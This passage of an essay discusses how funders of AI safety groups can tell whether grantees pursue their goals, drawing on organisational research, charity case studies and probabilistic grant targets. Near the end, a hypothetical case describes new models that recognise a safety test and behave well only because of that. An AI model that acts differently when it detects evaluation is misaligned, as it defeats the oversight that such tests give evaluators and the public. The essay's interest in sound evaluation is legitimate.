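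Departures affect what a funder can learn from the people who stay. A group of 20 might have 12 people who are confident that the work helps and eight who have serious doubts. If six of the doubters resign, the confident share rises from 60% to 86% without any new evidence about the work. A funder who visits later will find the team unusually united, so the funder should also talk to former employees and ask why they left.

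### What a change of course proves

Groups change direction for good reasons and bad ones, so a change is weak evidence by itself. Suppose that, of 100 groups, 50 are still guided by their goal and 50 by money or fashion. Over five years, 20 of the first 50 change course because they learned something, and 15 of the other 50 do so because their donors changed course. A group that has changed course then has a 57% chance of being guided by its goal, only slightly higher than the 50% it started with.

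A change is more informative when the group gives something up to make it. If five of the goal-guided groups give up a program that their funders still wanted to pay for, and only one of the others does, the chance that a group making this change is goal-guided is five in six (83%). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it may help to ask whether money explains a change. If the hypothetical evaluator moves into security research a month after its largest funder announces a program for it, the funder's money explains the move well enough. Money is a poor explanation if the evaluator instead ends its evaluations while companies are still asking for them and the grant has two years left.

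Consistency is also an ambiguous sign. A group that has done the same work for ten years may have stopped reconsidering it, or it may have been right the first time. Frequent changes might look more open-minded, but they would also fit the perpetual reform that Bromley and Powell describe.

The best evidence is what a group wrote down before it knew the outcome. Ngo proposes that people making complicated decisions state the beliefs their decisions depend on, so that others can expect them to respond if those beliefs prove false. The evaluator could state in its grant proposal that it will stop producing confidential reports if, within three years, no company has changed a safeguard or a release date because of one. If no company has done so by then and the evaluator stops, its staff were still working toward the goal. If the evaluator finds a new reason to continue, the funder should ask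 whether anyone on the staff had thought of that reason before the deadline.

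## Reduce one gap without widening the other

A funder who learns that the hypothetical evaluator delivered two evaluations instead of six will probably tighten the next grant. The funder might name the six tests, require 300 hours of hands-on work for each, and pay a sixth of the money when each report arrives. The evaluator would then very likely deliver all six, but it would also have a strong reason to run a listed test even after its staff had stopped believing in that test.

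Wijen argued in 2014 that this problem is inherent in opaque fields. Measures that close the policy-practice gap tend to widen the means-ends gap, and giving people more freedom to pursue the goal makes it easier for them to do nothing.

### How strict rules can defeat their purpose

Wijen starts with the people who write sustainability standards, who have good reason to fear that members will join in name only. A certified farm may get a higher price for its crop, and shoppers can't check its practices, so some farmers will be tempted to take the label and change nothing. Others are willing to comply but overlook something important or copy a neighbor who is doing it wrong.

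Standard setters respond with specific, uniform rules. Fairtrade's rules for hired labor, for example, cover training, child labor, forced labor, collective bargaining and safety. Standard setters also encourage compliance through better prices and the threat of losing the label. The Fair Labor Association strengthens that threat by sending auditors unannounced to clothing and shoe factories. Standard setters also teach members best practices. These measures make compliance more likely, and uniform rules are easy to inspect.

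But the problem the rules address is still as complicated as before. Wijen's main example is the ban on child labor. In a 2012 report by critics of Fairtrade, small farmers said that enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income and the children's chances of going to school. The critics also claimed that requiring small farmers to join cooperatives had worsened exploitation by local cocoa bosses. Conditions also differ from place to place and change over time. A fixed fishing quota, for example, can fail because fish migrate, and a farmer who knows a better local method may have to use the prescribed one instead. Standard setters who push harder for compliance may therefore end up further from their goal.

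Wijen argued this from theory and did not measure the trade-off. A ban on child labor could harm some families and still do more good than harm. Studies have long disagreed about whether the standards work, and *Issue opacity and sustainability standard effectiveness* (Wijen and Flowers, 2023) still described the evidence as mixed. We would expect mixed results if strictness sometimes backfires, but also if some standards are better than others. A real test would compare strict and lenient standards for the same crop in similar places.

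Wijen expects the trade-off to be weaker where results are easy to see. In athletics, for example, a few rules and strict drug tests need not get in the way of fair play. Some of the evaluator's results are also easy to see. Anyone can count how many planted hazards its staff find, so a funder loses little by setting strict terms for that exercise. Strict terms are riskier for an open-ended search for hazards that nobody has described yet.

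### Wijen's three remedies

Wijen doesn't think anyone can eliminate the trade-off in a very opaque field, but suggests three ways to reduce it.

One way is to think through a rule's side effects before imposing it. In a very poor region, this might show that limiting children's working hours and requiring employers to provide schooling works better than banning child labor. A funder who wants the evaluator to publish every finding within 30 days should ask how AI companies would react. If they stopped giving the evaluator access to new models, the funder would get prompt reports on outdated models.

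Another is to find and train members who care about the goal itself. Standard setters can screen applicants, explain the purpose of the rules and let members learn from one another, as some do through farmers' clubs. People who share the goal need fewer rules and can use better methods that the rule makers didn't think of. Wijen admits it would be naive to expect purely self-interested members to start caring about the goal. This is a reason for funders to spend more time choosing grantees and less time policing them, although any applicant can say it cares about existential risk.

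The last remedy is to keep a few core rules for everyone and add separate rules for different conditions. Small fisheries in developing countries have little data on their catch, so they need a different standard from the large ones that the Marine Stewardship Council certifies. Starbucks and Conservation International based a coffee standard on field trials in the countries where farmers would use it. An AI safety funder could require all its grantees to disclose who pays them and to keep records of their work, but write different terms for evaluators, training programs and theory groups.

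### A dispute about the word

Haack and Schoeneborn objected to calling both gaps decoupling, because a company that adopts a policy for show is managing what outsiders think of it, while one whose policy doesn't work has a technical problem. They saw institutional theory as the study of how people come to find an arrangement meaningful and proper. On this view, people often discover their goals by looking at the means they have, so there is no fixed goal for the means to drift away from.

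They also thought Wijen's trade-off was too static, because an empty promise may be a step toward the goal. A company that isn't keeping a promise can become "morally entrapped" as critics hold it to its word until its practice matches.

Wijen (2015), in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, replied that theoretical impurity was a minor fault if readers understood the trade-off. Meyer and Rowan had also written about rules that people wrongly take to be rational means to good ends. Wijen called it "outrageous" to suggest that scholars should study empty adoption rather than look for solutions, and agreed that empty promises sometimes turn into practice, but doubted that talking would always be enough. A factory facing expensive pollution controls has a reason to avoid them however often its managers meet their critics.

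The point about time is useful to a funder. Before calling the gap decoupling, the funder can ask a new evaluator when it will be able to keep its promise. People do often fit their goals to their means, but a funder should treat this as a warning sign of goal displacement.

### Four companies and 13 programs

In *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2025), Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues looked for companies that had kept the means-ends gap small. They used 81 interviews and 70 documents to compare two mining companies, a water company and a tobacco company, all under invented names. They identified 13 social or environmental programs that the companies had put into practice, then checked whether managers and the people each program was meant to help thought it had worked.

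Five of seven programs had achieved their purpose at one of the mining companies and the water company, compared with one of six at the other two companies. The more successful companies let local managers find out what was happening around their sites and change the programs accordingly. The more successful mining company consulted the community about its HIV program. Within three years, roughly 86% of its HIV-positive employees had registered, and nearly half of those had started therapy.

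At the less successful companies, headquarters set common standards and checked that everyone followed them. The other mining company formed a partnership with local authorities meant to benefit the region. The company obeyed the law and paid its taxes, but the authorities were corrupt and most of the money left the region. Residents occupied the mine, the government sent troops, and many people died. An audit of the company's tax payments would have found nothing wrong.

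The contrast between five of seven and one of six is less secure than it looks. For three of the 13 programs, managers reported success but the intended beneficiaries did not, and the researchers accepted the beneficiaries' accounts. If they had accepted the managers' accounts instead, the result would have been six of seven against three of six. They also decided to focus on means-ends decoupling after seeing that the companies' results differed, and developed their explanation from the same interviews. They acknowledge that differences in outside pressure may have contributed.

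Even so, Athanasopoulou and colleagues point out that funders, as outsiders, can see fairly easily whether an organization does the same thing everywhere, but not whether it learns. They suggest asking who has the authority to change a practice and what the organization learned from its failures. A funder could ask a tester at the evaluator, without the director in the room, which test the team changed last year and why.

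### Two charities that broke the rules

People inside an organization sometimes decide to ignore a regulator's rules. Dick and Coule (2020), in *Non-Conformance with Regulatory Codes in the Non-Profit Sector*, studied two British charities that departed from codes on how boards should govern. They interviewed 12 people and compared their accounts with official documents.

One charity that campaigned for people with disabilities described its board in its annual return as firmly in control. In practice, staff made most key decisions and raised problems with trustees over lunch before board meetings. The codes recommend that the board deal with staff through the chief executive, but staff thought direct contact protected the charity better. An earlier director had kept workers away from the board and, according to the current chief executive, spent heavily on taxis while people with learning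 disabilities emptied the bins.

The other charity was a museum whose chief executive was also a trustee and earned a salary from the museum's trading company. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, had allowed the dual role, but the museum's return to the commission did not mention the paid position. The chief executive once bought an exhibit with the agreement of three fellow trustees and told the other three afterward. People at the museum said its commercial income kept it going.

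Both charities argued that strict compliance would have hurt the mission. Dick and Coule left open whether either charity was achieving its goals and doubted that research could settle the question, so Athanasopoulou and colleagues go too far when they cite the study as evidence that charities are more likely to reach their goals if they can justify ignoring bad rules. The study does show how people defend breaking a rule, which is useful because good and bad reasons can sound alike.

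The disability charity has the stronger case. Letting people with disabilities run the organization was part of its mission, and no one in particular profited from the arrangement. At the museum, the person with the most to gain made the decisions. A funder whose grantee departs from a plan can ask who benefits and whether the grantee reported the change. Neither charity fully reported its change.

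### Written targets with a probability on each

If a funder sets the results it hopes for and leaves the methods open, it can hold a group to account without dictating its work. *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* proposes that the funder and the grantee agree in writing on a handful of targets before the grant is paid, and that the grantee state its chance of reaching each one. They then score the list once a year, keeping the missed targets on it. The targets should be outcomes, such as a law being passed. This would have stopped the grantee with 20 recommendations from reporting the recommendations themselves as a success.

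Lewars's firm drew up a plan like this with a climate advocacy group in 2025. Five of its targets were:

- protecting the subsidy for federal energy loans and other energy department funding (25%)
- keeping tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029 (60%)
- getting a bill on emissions intensity through the House (20%)
- getting the same bill through the Senate (30%)
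- passing a bipartisan bill to reform permits (65%)

These probabilities add up to 2, so the group expected about two successes. The table shows how likely three possible scores would be if the targets were independent. It compares an accurate group with an overconfident one, whose real chances are half of what it stated, and a cautious one, which has a 90% chance of reaching each target but states lower numbers to look good later.

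| Targets reached | Accurate group | Overconfident group | Overly cautious group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 32% | Under 0.01% |
| 2 | 38% | 21% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.02% | 59% |

Zero successes should worry a funder, especially since the group gave two of the targets better than even odds. But about one accurate group in 17 would get the same result through bad luck, so the funder should ask what went wrong before ending the grant. Two successes match the prediction, but an overconfident group would also get exactly two about a fifth of the time. Five successes are so unlikely for an accurate group that the funder should suspect the grantee of setting its probabilities too low.

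One year of scores is weaker evidence than the table implies, because the targets are not independent. Two of them concern the same bill, and a political shift in Congress could affect all five. Scores of zero and five are therefore more common than the table shows, even for accurate groups. Some targets also take longer than a year to score. For example, nobody can say before 2029 whether the tax credits lasted. Over five years, with 25 similar but independent targets, an accurate group would average ten successes and have only about a 2% chance of five or fewer, while the overconfident group would average five.

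The scores also don't show what the group contributed. A bill with a 65% chance of passing might have had a 60% chance without the group's help. A funder can ask for both estimates, so the group has to say how much difference it expects to make.

For the hypothetical evaluator, the list might include finding at least 12 of 20 planted hazards (70%), persuading a company to change a safeguard or a release date (20%), and having a regulator adopt one of its methods (15%). For policy groups, a commenter on Lewars's article suggested checking whether draft laws use definitions from a group's publications and whether a provision survives amendment. None of these targets requires a fixed number of reports, so staff could drop a useless test without missing a target.

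### Burden, gaming and power

Lewars estimates that the plan would take a grantee about half a day. A commenter who has worked inside an organization replied that it usually takes longer, even for one funder, and becomes very time-consuming when several funders each negotiate their own targets. Lewars, who has also worked on the charity side, answered that scoring the climate plan would take less than ten minutes, but conceded this might be "a bit simplistic."

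If five funders each took up three days of the evaluator's time, the total of 15 working days would be less than 1% of the year for a staff of ten, but over 3% for a staff of two. Conflicting targets could be a bigger burden than the paperwork, such as when one funder rewards confidential work with companies and another rewards publication. Lewars and the commenter agreed that funders should share targets. Lewars added that one funder could negotiate this with another more easily than a grantee could.

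Groups can also game the targets. Lewars thinks the probabilities help prevent this. A fundraiser may promise impressive milestones, but the program staff then have to estimate the chance of reaching each one. If they put 95% on everything, the funder can ask whether the targets are worth reaching. A determined group could still choose targets that only look difficult, or accept a gutted bill so it can count it as passed. Honest staff may slip into surrogation, treating the list of targets as the mission. A funder can weaken these incentives by not tying renewal to the number of targets met. Lewars thinks missing an ambitious target is usually more useful than having a perfect record.

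The funder's power is harder to deal with. Lewars calls it a huge red flag if a group won't agree to ambitious, clearly defined targets. That seems fair when a group rejects every target, but a group that thinks one target is wrong may sign anyway because its staff's salaries depend on the grant. A funder could make disagreement a normal part of applying by asking every applicant which target it would most like to replace.

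Someone also has to judge whether the group reached its targets. The staff know the most but have reasons to judge generously. In the company study, managers were more optimistic than beneficiaries whenever the two disagreed. An outside reviewer has less at stake but may reward whatever is easiest to see. Outside advisers can also have their own interests. For example, Lewars, who runs an advisory firm, recommends that donors giving more than $1 million a year hire a consultant or an advisory firm.

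As a reasonable compromise, the evaluator could score itself and an outsider could check one or two randomly chosen targets by calling the people who supposedly used the work. Funders could check their own predictions the same way. According to Lewars, even GiveWell only began systematic reviews of its past grants in 2025, and it found that some had done much better than its models predicted and others worse.

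### Fixed and flexible grants

Suppose that in June the evaluator's staff discover that new models recognize one of the six tests and behave well only because they recognize it. If the grant pays for six named evaluations, the staff have to run the test anyway or lose a sixth of the money. If they run it, the funder gets all six reports, but one contains a reassuring result that the staff don't trust. A more flexible grant would let them spend the weeks that test takes on something better.

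The same flexibility would let the evaluator drop a test because the test embarrassed a company whose models the evaluator needs access to. In both cases, the funder would receive five reports and an explanation.

| Grant terms | Main advantage | Gap it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Six named evaluations, with payment on delivery | The funder can easily check delivery | Means-ends: staff run tests they no longer believe in |
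| Money for whatever testing the evaluator thinks best | Staff can act on what they learn | Policy-practice: staff avoid difficult work and call it judgment |
| Six planned evaluations, of which the evaluator may replace two after written notice | Staff can adapt, and the funder can see why | A little of both: a third useless test stays, or a weak excuse gets through |

Whether fixed or flexible terms are better depends on how often tests become useless and how often evaluators abuse their freedom. In an invented example, $1.4 million pays for six evaluations, or about $233,000 each. If two of them become useless every other year, the fixed grant wastes an average of $233,000 a year. If an evaluator that abuses the flexible grant wastes half the money, or $700,000, the flexible grant wastes less on average as long as fewer than one evaluator in three would abuse it. A funder who knows little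 about a new group might reasonably begin with fixed terms and relax them later.

Under the mixed terms, the evaluator should send the funder the notice before the work stops, explaining what the staff learned, what they will do instead, and whether a company asked for the change. The director and the people who run the test should sign it. If the funder accepts the notice, the evaluator has openly changed its promise and there is no policy-practice gap. The funder should also keep the notices, because it can infer little about an evaluator's motives from one dropped test. If every test the evaluator has dropped after three years is one that a company disliked, the funder should go back to naming all six.
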